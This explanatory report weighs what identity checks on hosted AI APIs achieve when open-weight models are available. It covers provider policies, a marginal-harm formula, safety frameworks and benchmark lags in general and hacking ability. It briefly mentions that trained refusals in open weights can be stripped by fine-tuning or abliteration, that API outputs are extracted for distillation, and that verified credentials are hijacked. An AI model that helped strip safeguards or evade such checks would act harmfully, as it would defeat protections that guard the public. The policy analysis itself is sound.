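# Open-weight models and what identity checks on AI APIs still achieve

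## Identity checks on hosted models and the objection to them

Identity verification on AI services checks which real person or organisation is behind an account, usually using a government document and a live image of the holder's face. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has asked some software developers to verify their identity since April 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began checking some users in 2026. Both companies say the checks help prevent misuse. Critics reply that people can download models of similar ability and run them without an account, so the checks burden honest users and stop few others. The strength of this objection depends mostly on how good the downloadable models are and what misusers actually do.

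### Hosted models and downloaded ones

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file to itself or licenses it to a few partners, and customers can reach the model only through services the developer controls or licenses, such as a chat app or an application programming interface (API). Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes an API as a way for one program to send requests to another and get results back.

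To use GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, a programmer puts its name in the model field of a request, as OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs, and sends the request over the internet. The host's servers run the model and return text, so the weights never reach the customer. Customers pay by the token, which is a fragment of a word. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a standard price of $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million received.

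A host knows a fair amount about its customers before it checks their identity. An unofficial guide on OpenAI's developer forum, *FAQ: Getting started with the OpenAI API*, says newcomers should expect to pay in advance with a bank card linked to their name and country, and that calls from an unsupported country can lead to an instant ban. It also describes automated checks that classify API traffic in bulk. The value of an identity check is therefore whatever it adds to the card details and logs the host already has.

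A developer that hosts a closed model can also update, restrict or withdraw it and see who is using it for what, as CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, points out. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI at the point of use, and found that major providers already use commercial technology for fifteen of them in production. This finding applies only when a commercial host cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. Ansari treats such measures as less effective when people run models on their own hardware.

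An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall the file and gets no record of what people do with their copies. Most safeguards against harmful use, such as filters, monitoring and bans, stay with the host. The model's trained refusals come with the weights, but anyone with a copy can weaken them by fine-tuning (training the model further on selected data) or remove them with a technique called abliteration. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore treats deployment-time safeguards as largely absent for these models.

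Many companies run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access through an API. Such a host can keep logs, demand documents and close accounts much as OpenAI can, but it cannot keep a banned customer away from the model, because the same weights are available elsewhere. "Using an open-weight model" may therefore mean self-hosting, on hardware one owns or rents, or opening an account with a company that hosts the model, and only self-hosting avoids a model host.

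### OpenAI's organisation verification

OpenAI provides API access through an "organisation", an account for managing billing and permissions that even a lone programmer has. In April 2025 it began verifying organisations. IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a 'first step,' say analysts* reported that, at launch, verification required a government-issued ID from a supported country, and one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it did this because "a small minority of developers" were deliberately breaking its usage policies. Biometric Update reported the move alongside OpenAI's announcement that it would remove accounts of users from China and North Korea whom it suspected of malicious uses, including surveillance and influence operations.

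The check never covered every model and feature. Verification unlocked streaming (receiving an answer piece by piece as the model writes it) for o3, then a new reasoning model, along with summaries of the reasoning behind answers, according to 2025 help text that a developer quoted in *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*. Customers in the two highest usage tiers could mostly use o3 without showing a document, and those in lower tiers could verify to get access, according to another quotation in *03 api access generates a 404 (Not Found) error*. When GPT-5 arrived, developers in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum found that they could call it unverified but could not stream its answers. The unofficial guide, as of February 2026, listed more blocked items, including GPT-5 for new accounts, an image generator, the Sora 2 video model and a tool for building agents.

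Concern about misuse alone does not explain this pattern well. Someone who wants instructions for a crime gets the same instructions whether they arrive word by word or all at once. Summaries of a model's reasoning, however, are attractive to a rival who wants to train on them. The streaming rule may also have a safety reason, since a host can screen a finished answer before sending it but has less chance to screen a stream.

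OpenAI has since rewritten the rules. In OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, as it stood in November 2026, the 90-day rule and the list of models are gone. OpenAI now reserves the right to ask for identity verification, business verification or both before a customer uses certain products, features, models or programmes. The main terms are these:

- A person must present an original, physical, unexpired document: a passport, driving licence, national or state identity card, residence permit or employment authorisation card. OpenAI refuses photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs, and may ask for a selfie.
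- One person can verify only one account or organisation. As worded, this is stricter than the old limit, because no waiting period ends it.
- A business gives its legal name, address, official documents and intended use, plus a tax or registration number if OpenAI asks. OpenAI may compare these with official records and run a risk screening.
- A customer whom OpenAI does not approve keeps the access they already had.

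Customers cannot easily tell in advance which model will trigger an identity check. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra lists streaming as a supported feature and sets out three usage tiers, without requiring verification for any of them. This is weak evidence that the model is open to everyone, since OpenAI can ask an account to verify at any time.

### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic told users by email on 10 June 2026 that a new privacy policy would introduce identity and age verification from 8 July, according to a timeline in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*. The same article reports that a week later a developer posted a screenshot of ChatGPT asking for a document and a live video selfie, so ordinary chat users of both companies can now be asked to verify their identity.

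Anthropic verifies only some Claude users. As of November 2026, its *Identity verification on Claude* describes a rollout for "a few use cases". Users may see a prompt when they try to use certain capabilities, which Anthropic does not name, during routine platform integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. Individuals need a physical photo ID and a phone with a camera. Organisations, which the August wording did not mention, must also provide their legal name, address and registration number. An outside firm, Persona Identities, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic can view the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy the images or train models on identity data.

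*Your Anonymous AI Usage Is Coming To An End*, a newsletter article on the mid-2026 change, reported that Claude's business and enterprise plans and its API were not affected. If so, the check at first applied to people using the chat interface but not to the API, which is the channel best suited to automated misuse at scale. Anthropic later added business verification, which suggests that it has been widening the check. Both companies also run separate programmes that give approved users fewer restrictions for security work.

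### What providers want from a check

Both companies give preventing misuse as their first reason for identity checks, and it is the one critics usually attack, but it is far from the only one. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* lists the research firm's guesses at OpenAI's motives: blocking developers from hostile countries, enforcing rate limits, protecting the models from intellectual-property theft, and connecting real identities to harmful prompts that slip past the guardrails.

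The companies' own rules reflect some of these purposes. In August 2026, Anthropic's grounds for banning an account after verification included account creation from an unsupported location and use by someone under 18. OpenAI limits each person to one account, which makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new email address, although OpenAI does not state that purpose. Age checks are partly a separate matter. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* cites legal requirements in some locations and describes a different procedure.

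Resale needs its own rule, because a check on a reseller does not identify the reseller's customers. OpenAI changed its usage policies on 21 October 2026 so that, from 20 November, anyone running a model router or gateway that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models needs its approval. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* reports that approved operators must also investigate suspected misuse and apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards. An app that only builds a model into its own features does not need approval under this rule.

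The last purpose is to hinder distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. IT Brew's account of the 2025 launch cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft researchers had seen people they linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

### The objection

In its strongest form, the objection is that a check prevents harm only if it turns away someone who would have misused the hosted model and who has no adequate substitute. Determined misusers can download a comparable model, remove its refusals and run it where no AI company keeps logs. On this view, the people still being checked are overwhelmingly honest, and they lose time, privacy and sometimes access. Worse, a misuser who leaves is no longer visible to the one company that might have noticed the misuse and acted on it. This movement from a checked service to another tool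 is called displacement. If it were complete and put misusers at no disadvantage, the check would prevent no harm.

Uren (2026) made the central claim in Lawfare in June, under a heading that described the debate over Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, as moot because freely available models had closed the gap. Uren was criticising attempts to limit who gets powerful models. As a point about prevention, the argument applies at least as strongly to identity checks, which are a weaker measure because they admit most people who can show a valid document. Some people who want more safety measures have a similar worry. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that open models will probably undermine most or all of the defences proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Ansari also cites Alexander, who thinks capable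 open-weight models make control through computing chokepoints partly obsolete, and Gomes, who warns that restricting access to open-weight models without governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere.

Complaints about the burden come mainly from developers. The post *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification* calls the check ineffective and an intrusion on privacy, and points out that Persona's terms allow it to keep face-scan data for up to three years after a person's last interaction. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a developer describes passing Persona's check in August 2025, being refused access without explanation, and turning to competitors. These are anecdotes from people annoyed enough to post, so they don't show how often the process fails.

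Defenders of the checks seldom claim that misusers have no alternatives. Sean McHale, a partner at the consultancy West Monroe, told IT Brew that verification was a way to track threat actors, and compared it to the customer checks that cryptocurrency firms run against money laundering. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that verification will make activity easier to track and provide some deterrence, but also that some users will switch vendors or host their own models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Egan and Heim, proposes that the US government make sure companies renting out computing power for advanced AI know who their customers are. That could extend checks to some people who run models on large amounts of rented hardware, but not to those whose own computers are powerful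 enough.

The tracing argument also has critics. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, told IT Brew that identity checks give a false sense of security because criminals hijack the credentials of people who have already passed them. In *Papers at the Front Door*, Avis (2026) cites a recent series of attacks on South Korean banks to argue that an identity register would have done no better at finding the suspect, who had left his own files open on the internet. The case is also awkward for the objection based on downloadable models, since their existence had not drawn the attacker away from hosted ones. He used Claude Code, a paid hosted product, alongside a free Chinese hacking tool.

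Identity checks serve several purposes, and the objection is strong against some of them and nearly irrelevant to others. Much of the disagreement comes from treating the checks as having a single purpose.

| Purpose of the check | What a comparable downloadable model does to it |
|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Defeats it, if the model is good enough for the harm in question and the misuser can run it |
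| Keeping banned users out | Leaves the ban intact at that service, but the user can carry on elsewhere |
| Excluding unsupported regions | Leaves any legal duty intact, but weakens the attempt to deny those regions the capability |
| Controlling resale | Reduces demand for resold access, except from buyers who want the closed model itself |
| Hindering distillation | Very little, since the copier needs the closed model's own outputs |
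| Checking age | Leaves the provider's legal duty intact, though a minor can use another tool |
| Tracing misuse | Removes the people who leave, and does nothing to the record of those who stay |

Distillation is the clearest exception. Truth on the Market, which opposes restrictions on open weights, points out that by the US government's own account, the conduct it has recently tried to punish involved fraudulent API access and smuggled chips. Identity checks are meant to catch things like fraudulent API access.

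For misuse and tracing, the argument cannot go much further without evidence. Anyone assessing a check needs answers to the following questions:

1. When a check turns a misuser away and an alternative exists, how much harm does the check avert?
2. How far behind the best closed models are open-weight models, in ability and in months?
3. Which kinds of misuse need the best model available, and which need only an adequate one?
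4. How much money, hardware and skill does it take to run an open-weight model without identifying oneself to anybody?
5. Which models have investigators actually found attackers using?
6. Once misuse has happened, what does a verified name add to payment records, network addresses and logs?
7. Do identity checks affect how good the open-weight alternatives become?
8. Given all that, for which models and functions is a check worth what it costs honest users?

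## How to calculate what a check averts when there is an alternative

The harm an identity check averts is the damage that the people it blocks would have done with the hosted model, minus the damage they still do without it. Counting everything they had planned would overstate the benefit, because some will switch to a downloaded model and others could have done part of the job with a search engine. Researchers faced the same problem when they tried to assess the danger of open-weight models, and their method also applies here.

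### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is how much they raise the risk of deliberate misuse above what closed models, or older technology such as web search, already allow. A model that accurately describes a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same facts are on the open internet.

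An analysis of this kind takes six steps. The analyst first names the threat and the people behind it, since a lone hacker and a state have very different means. The analyst then describes the risk that existed before open models and the defences society already had. The remaining steps are to look for evidence that open models add to the risk, ask how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of those six could show by itself that open weights had increased the risk, though the gaps did not make the studies wrong.

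They also tried the method on two harms. They rated the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and there was no evidence that any had succeeded with an open model. They rated it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because anyone can tune an open image model to a particular person, get round its guardrails and run it on a laptop. A marginal-risk estimate needs a date because model capabilities change. The rating for software flaws is from early 2024. By September 2026, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

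NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, built its 2024 report on open weights around the same idea. It counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed weights, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights already in circulation. The last condition matters here because nobody can recall published weights. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with such baselines.

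Kapoor and colleagues ask what open weights add to existing tools, but they also allow for other baselines, including a model that its developer offers only through an API. Their method can therefore be used to judge an identity check, by including open weights in the baseline with existing tools and asking what the check adds.

### The formula

The calculation needs six quantities:

- N is the number of people who would misuse the closed model through its API if there were no check.
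- e is the share of them who get past the check, with a false, stolen or borrowed identity or simply with their own.
- s is the share of those stopped who move to an open-weight model.
- C is the average harm one of these people does with the closed model.
- O is the average harm the same person does with the open-weight model.
- Z is the average harm the same person does with neither.

C, O and Z can be in any unit, such as money stolen, as long as all three use the same one. They measure the harm done after any safeguards apply, not a model's raw ability.

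Without the check, total harm is N × C. With it, the share e still do C each. Those the check stops do O if they switch and Z if they don't, which averages sO + (1 − s)Z. The check therefore averts the difference between C and that average, for each person stopped:

Harm averted = N(1 − e)[C − sO − (1 − s)Z]

Adding and subtracting O inside the bracket splits it into two more useful parts:

**Harm averted = N(1 − e)[(C − O) + (1 − s)(O − Z)]**

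The first part, C − O, is the capability gap. Every misuser who is turned away loses at least this much, even one who switches to another model right away. The second part, convenience, covers people who could have switched but didn't because they lacked the skill, hardware or patience, or had never heard of the alternative.

Suppose that N is 100, C is 10, O is 6 and Z is 2, that 30% get past the check, and that 80% of the rest switch. These numbers are invented for illustration. Without the check, the 100 people do 1,000 units of harm. With it, the 30 who get past do 300 units and the other 70 do 364. The check therefore averts 336 units, 280 from the capability gap and 56 from convenience.

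The value of tracing must be added separately because it comes largely from different people. Any prevention comes from the 70 people the check stops, while a verified name helps investigators mainly with the 30 who got in, provided the name is really theirs. The loss of the host's logs on people who leave counts against that gain.

The formula also omits the burden on honest users. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their framework, which provides no way to weigh the benefits of an open release against its risks. Averting 336 units of harm may or may not justify a check, depending on how many legitimate customers it delays or shuts out.

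Averages over all misusers can mislead. Skilled criminals are probably better both at getting past a check and at running their own models. If so, the people a check stops are less skilled than misusers in general, and s should describe the people stopped. If skilled criminals also do most of the harm, the check averts less, because it mainly stops people whose C was small. It is safer to run the calculation separately for each kind of misuse and each kind of misuser, in line with the first of the six steps.

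C should count what someone can do with a closed service and open-weight models together, because a person with an account on the closed service can use both. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that two models with different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone. If so, the check prevents people from combining the models, and comparing the two models' separate test scores will understate C − O.

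### What the objection needs to be true

To claim that downloadable models make checks pointless is to assume that O equals C, s is close to 1, and tracing is worth nothing. In the table, O and s change first, then C, while N stays at 100, e at 0.3 and Z at 2.

| Situation | C | O | s | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 6 | 0.8 | 336 |
| All those stopped switch | 10 | 6 | 1 | 280 |
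| The open-weight model is as harmful as the closed one | 10 | 10 | 0.8 | 112 |
| Both of these | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong safeguards on the closed model | 4 | 6 | 0.8 | −84 |

In this example, the check would lose only a sixth of its value if every blocked misuser switched, because they would be using a worse tool. It would lose two-thirds if instead the two models were equally capable. Showing only that misusers can switch is therefore a weak argument against the check. In practice, how far O falls short of C depends on the lag between open and closed models, and on whether the misuse needs the better model.

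When O equals C, the check prevents misuse only by people who don't switch to the alternative. Williams and colleagues give two reasons to think there would be some. A misuser may not know which model would help most, and may stay with a famous one that is less useful. They also think switching is probably easy in most cases but could be relatively hard for someone going from a closed model to an open one, which is the switch considered here. They argue for both points but don't measure either, and a determined group with some technical skill would get past either obstacle.

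Avivah Litan's warning that criminals hijack verified people's credentials is about evasion (e) and would hold even if nobody had ever published a model's weights. Raising e to 0.9 in the starting case cuts the harm averted from 336 units to 48. A higher e moves the result closer to zero but cannot change its sign.

### When a check makes things worse

The last row of the table is negative because the check pushes people from a monitored model to an unmonitored one. C measures what a misuser achieves on a service that refuses some requests, filters others, watches for patterns and closes accounts, so a very capable model can still have a low C. An open-weight model may be less capable but lead to more harm, because its user can strip out the refusals and nobody is watching. If safeguards keep C at 4 while O is 6, the hundred misusers do 400 units of harm without the check and 484 with it.

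Even when C is lower than O, some of the people the check stops will give up. The check therefore does net harm only if s, the share who switch, is greater than (C − Z)/(O − Z), which is one half in this example.

A misuser who would do better with an open-weight model has every reason to be using one already. The check therefore causes a loss in this case only if a good number of misusers are on the hosted service by mistake, out of habit, or because they underestimate the monitoring, and the check prompts them to look elsewhere. That seems plausible for amateurs and less so for professionals.

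It is also unclear how much safeguards lower C. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are inherently safer, since safeguards on APIs fail too. They add that looking for software flaws is often legitimate work, so a host may struggle to tell an attacker from a defender. Safeguards therefore probably lower C less for hacking than for requests with few innocent explanations. O also depends on where a misuser moves to, since it will be lower on servers that a company monitors than on a home machine.

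Considering only prevention, a company that trusts its monitoring therefore has less to gain from turning people away. It may even prefer to keep them on its API, where it can monitor them.

### The excuse that others already offer it

Reasoning from alternatives is easy to abuse. If one developer may discount harm that people could do with another developer's model, so may all the others, and each can use the rest as an excuse. Williams and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They also compare the argument to a defence that the operators of five asbestos mines could make if all five had employed the same worker and exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal disease. Each operator could truthfully say that the worker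 would have fallen ill without its mine, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

They describe two ways the habit could erode standards. In a race to the bottom, the least careful developer sets the baseline and the others lower their standards to match. In the slower version, many small increases in risk each look acceptable and nobody adds them up. In the starting example, if four successive open-weight releases each raise O by one unit, O rises from 6 to 10 and the value of the check falls by 224, from 336 to 112. Each release accounts for 56 of those units, and any of the four developers could call its own contribution modest.

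The criticism is right that this calculation can be used as an excuse, but that doesn't make the calculation wrong. A low figure for an identity check means only that the check averts little harm. The remaining harm may still be unacceptable, and the figure doesn't justify dropping the company's filters as well. NTIA used marginal risk throughout and, in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, recommended against restricting the wide availability of model weights. It still rejected the idea that the existence of equally unsafe systems makes it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

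It also matters whether the alternative exists only because of a rival's lax policy, which the rival or a government can change. Suppose five companies host equally good closed models, and open-weight models are some way behind, as in the starting case. If only one company introduces a check, the people it stops can go to any of the other four and lose nothing, so the check averts no harm. Each of the five would be correct to calculate zero for a check it introduced alone. If all five introduce the check together, the best remaining alternative is the weaker open-weight model, and they avert 336 units of harm for every hundred misusers. A company that treats its rivals' lax policies as fixed helps to keep them in place.

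Weights that people have already downloaded cannot be recalled, so it is fair to count them in full when judging a check. The criticism still mostly applies to unreleased weights, because the developer can still choose whether to release them.

### Rival models in company safety frameworks

Most large AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy on what protections a dangerous model must have before the company trains or releases it. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with one in October 2025. At least six, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. These clauses cover safeguards against severe harm in general, but the same reasoning applies to identity checks.

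OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) is the most explicit, with a section headed "Marginal risk". If another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. OpenAI was still rating models under the framework on 1 September 2026, although two weeks earlier it had promised to revise the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

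The condition about overall risk is hard to meet. For a measure that keeps misusers out, OpenAI would have to show that the rival model is as useful for harm and that misusers would readily move to it, which is roughly what the objection to identity checks assumes.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and gave the argument a larger role. The previous version promised safeguards that would reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level, with an exception if a competitor passed a danger threshold without safeguards. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company says it cannot commit alone to the standards it recommends for the whole industry. But it sets conditions on using marginal risk. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small. If it relies partly on marginal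 risk when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors and how this affected the decision. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and one other officer.

The policy also holds Anthropic to a stricter standard if all the other developers of comparably powerful models can make a strong case that theirs are safe. Anthropic then promises to match them, and to delay its own work until it does. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments, but on balance it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

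Other companies build the comparison into their definition of a dangerous model. In its 2025 framework, Microsoft considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models. The test in Meta's 2025 framework was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which no model could do if an equally capable one was already available. The test in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is now whether a model would "substantially contribute", which on its face leaves Meta much less room to point to other models. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version allowed weaker security for a model no more capable than public models that had weaker security. Google replaced that version in April 2026 with version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

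A fixed baseline avoids the problem of drift. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says developers choose between a baseline set at one point in time and a marginal one. Several developers now use both. One test for biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools of 2021. Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example baseline for novel biological and chemical weapons. A rival's later release can't make a model look safer on such a test. But a fixed baseline can't show whether a particular check still averts anything, because the people the check turns away will use today's models.

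That requires an up-to-date estimate of O, which is easier to make for open-weight models than for closed ones. Williams and colleagues stress how hard it is for a company to judge a competitor's abilities and safeguards from outside. With published weights, anyone who has the hardware can test the model directly, with its refusals removed. A test on the day of publication still gives only a lower bound on the harm the model may later make possible. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, that further training by users can weaken a model's protections after release.

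## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The capability gap, C − O, is hard to measure directly in units of harm, so researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They usually express the difference as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months. Much of that spread comes from differences in method and in the skill tested.

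### How to calculate a lag

An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as high. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. In the May 2026 data of Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the index, the first closed model above that score is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. The lag is therefore 153 days, or about five months.

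The distance to the best closed model in points is separate from the lag in time. When K2.6 came out, the best closed model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, about six points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the distance rose to almost eight points while the lag rose by three days. Scores from different years are also hard to compare, because Epoch recalculates the scale as new results come in. The same model, OpenAI's o3, scored 144 in the October 2025 data and 147 in May 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, but subtracting K2.6's 151.6 from that would not give a reliable distance.

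Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different composite, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and found that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's score 64 days earlier. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

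Raschka counts from the day the weights became public. That is the right date for judging an identity check, because until then the developer controls access as it would with a closed model. Moonshot, for example, was already offering K3.1 Pro through its own API in October. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks.

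Another method measures the time between a closed model first passing a threshold, such as 50% on a benchmark, and an open-weight model passing it too. Suppose closed models pass 50% in January and 60% in June, and an open-weight model passes both in August. The ordinary lag is two months. The threshold method records two gaps, of seven months and two months, so it tends to give larger numbers. A company considering an identity check wants to know how long a new ability stays out of reach of people without an account, and the threshold method arguably comes closer to measuring that.

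Both methods measure how long ago closed models first had the abilities that open-weight models have now. Until an open-weight model matches today's best closed model, nobody can measure how long that model's lead will last.

### General ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months, or about seven index points, since January 2023. In a May 2026 update, it reported a lag of four months, or eight points, for the first five months of 2026.

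For each day in the period, Epoch takes the best open-weight model then available and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This rule favors open-weight models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of repeated calculations on resampled data. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the 2026 average lag would have been six months. Six months is the better figure for estimating O, since an open-weight model that only might equal a closed one is probably worse.

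Raschka's lags are mostly shorter: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro in 2026. They are measured on release day, when open-weight developers are closest to the lead, whereas Epoch's average includes the wait between releases. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. That lag matters to a company that won't use Chinese models, but criminals are unlikely to avoid them, so the relevant lag here is that of the best open-weight model from any country.

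It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed models that opened each new era. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models in September 2024. In the current era of models that act as agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. It concludes that catching up takes half as long in each era as in the one before, but three eras are weak evidence of a trend. Epoch's averages for the lag rose slightly over a similar period. The threshold method, applied to 17 benchmarks, shows that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and then grew.

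Benchmark scores can also overstate how useful a model is. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the SemiAnalysis tests, yet the analysts preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it. Someone misusing another model can get some of that advantage by running it in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness (the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out tasks). GLM-5.3 ranked second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of difficult software projects, while running in Claude Code, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense*.

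### Why private benchmarks show a larger gap

Open-weight models in 2026 were roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on the nine public benchmarks among those 17, and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions testers try to keep secret.

The most likely reason is that developers can prepare for a public test. They may train on its questions, deliberately or by accident, or on tasks they built to resemble it. Epoch suspects open-weight developers do this more aggressively than their closed rivals, which would raise their models' public scores more than their ability at other tasks. If so, the private figure is a better guide to how the models would do on unfamiliar work, such as breaking into a particular company's network.

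The private figure may still be somewhat too high. Testers often protect their questions by running open-weight models through outside hosts that promise to keep no data, but some of these hosts run the models badly. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency NIST, avoided the hosting problem by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on its own cloud servers, and it still found the pattern. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put it well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own unpublished software benchmark. The scores below are percentages. Mythos Preview is the Anthropic model at the centre of the debate that Uren called moot.

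| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks from known flaws (ExploitBench, public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond, public) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

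GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public software test and 36 on the private one. The private test's secrecy is probably not the only reason for the wider gap, because models also score close together near the top of any easy test. On one set of high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 was within two points of all three closed models. Across its benchmarks, CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025.

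The private-benchmark effect extends to images. Open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### Hacking ability

Hacking should be measured separately because a model can be closer to the leaders in one skill than in another. On CAISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, so it trailed by four months there rather than six.

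The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reached a similar result in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, taking programs apart and breaking codes. The tasks have four levels of difficulty: 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner and eight suit an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

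AISI's other test is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Given access to the network, a model tries to complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best at hacking. AISI puts the overall lag of both open-weight models at 4 to 7 months, but V4-Pro was evidently further behind on this network.

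AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the lag had narrowed. It treats the network result as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain long tasks. The simulations also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

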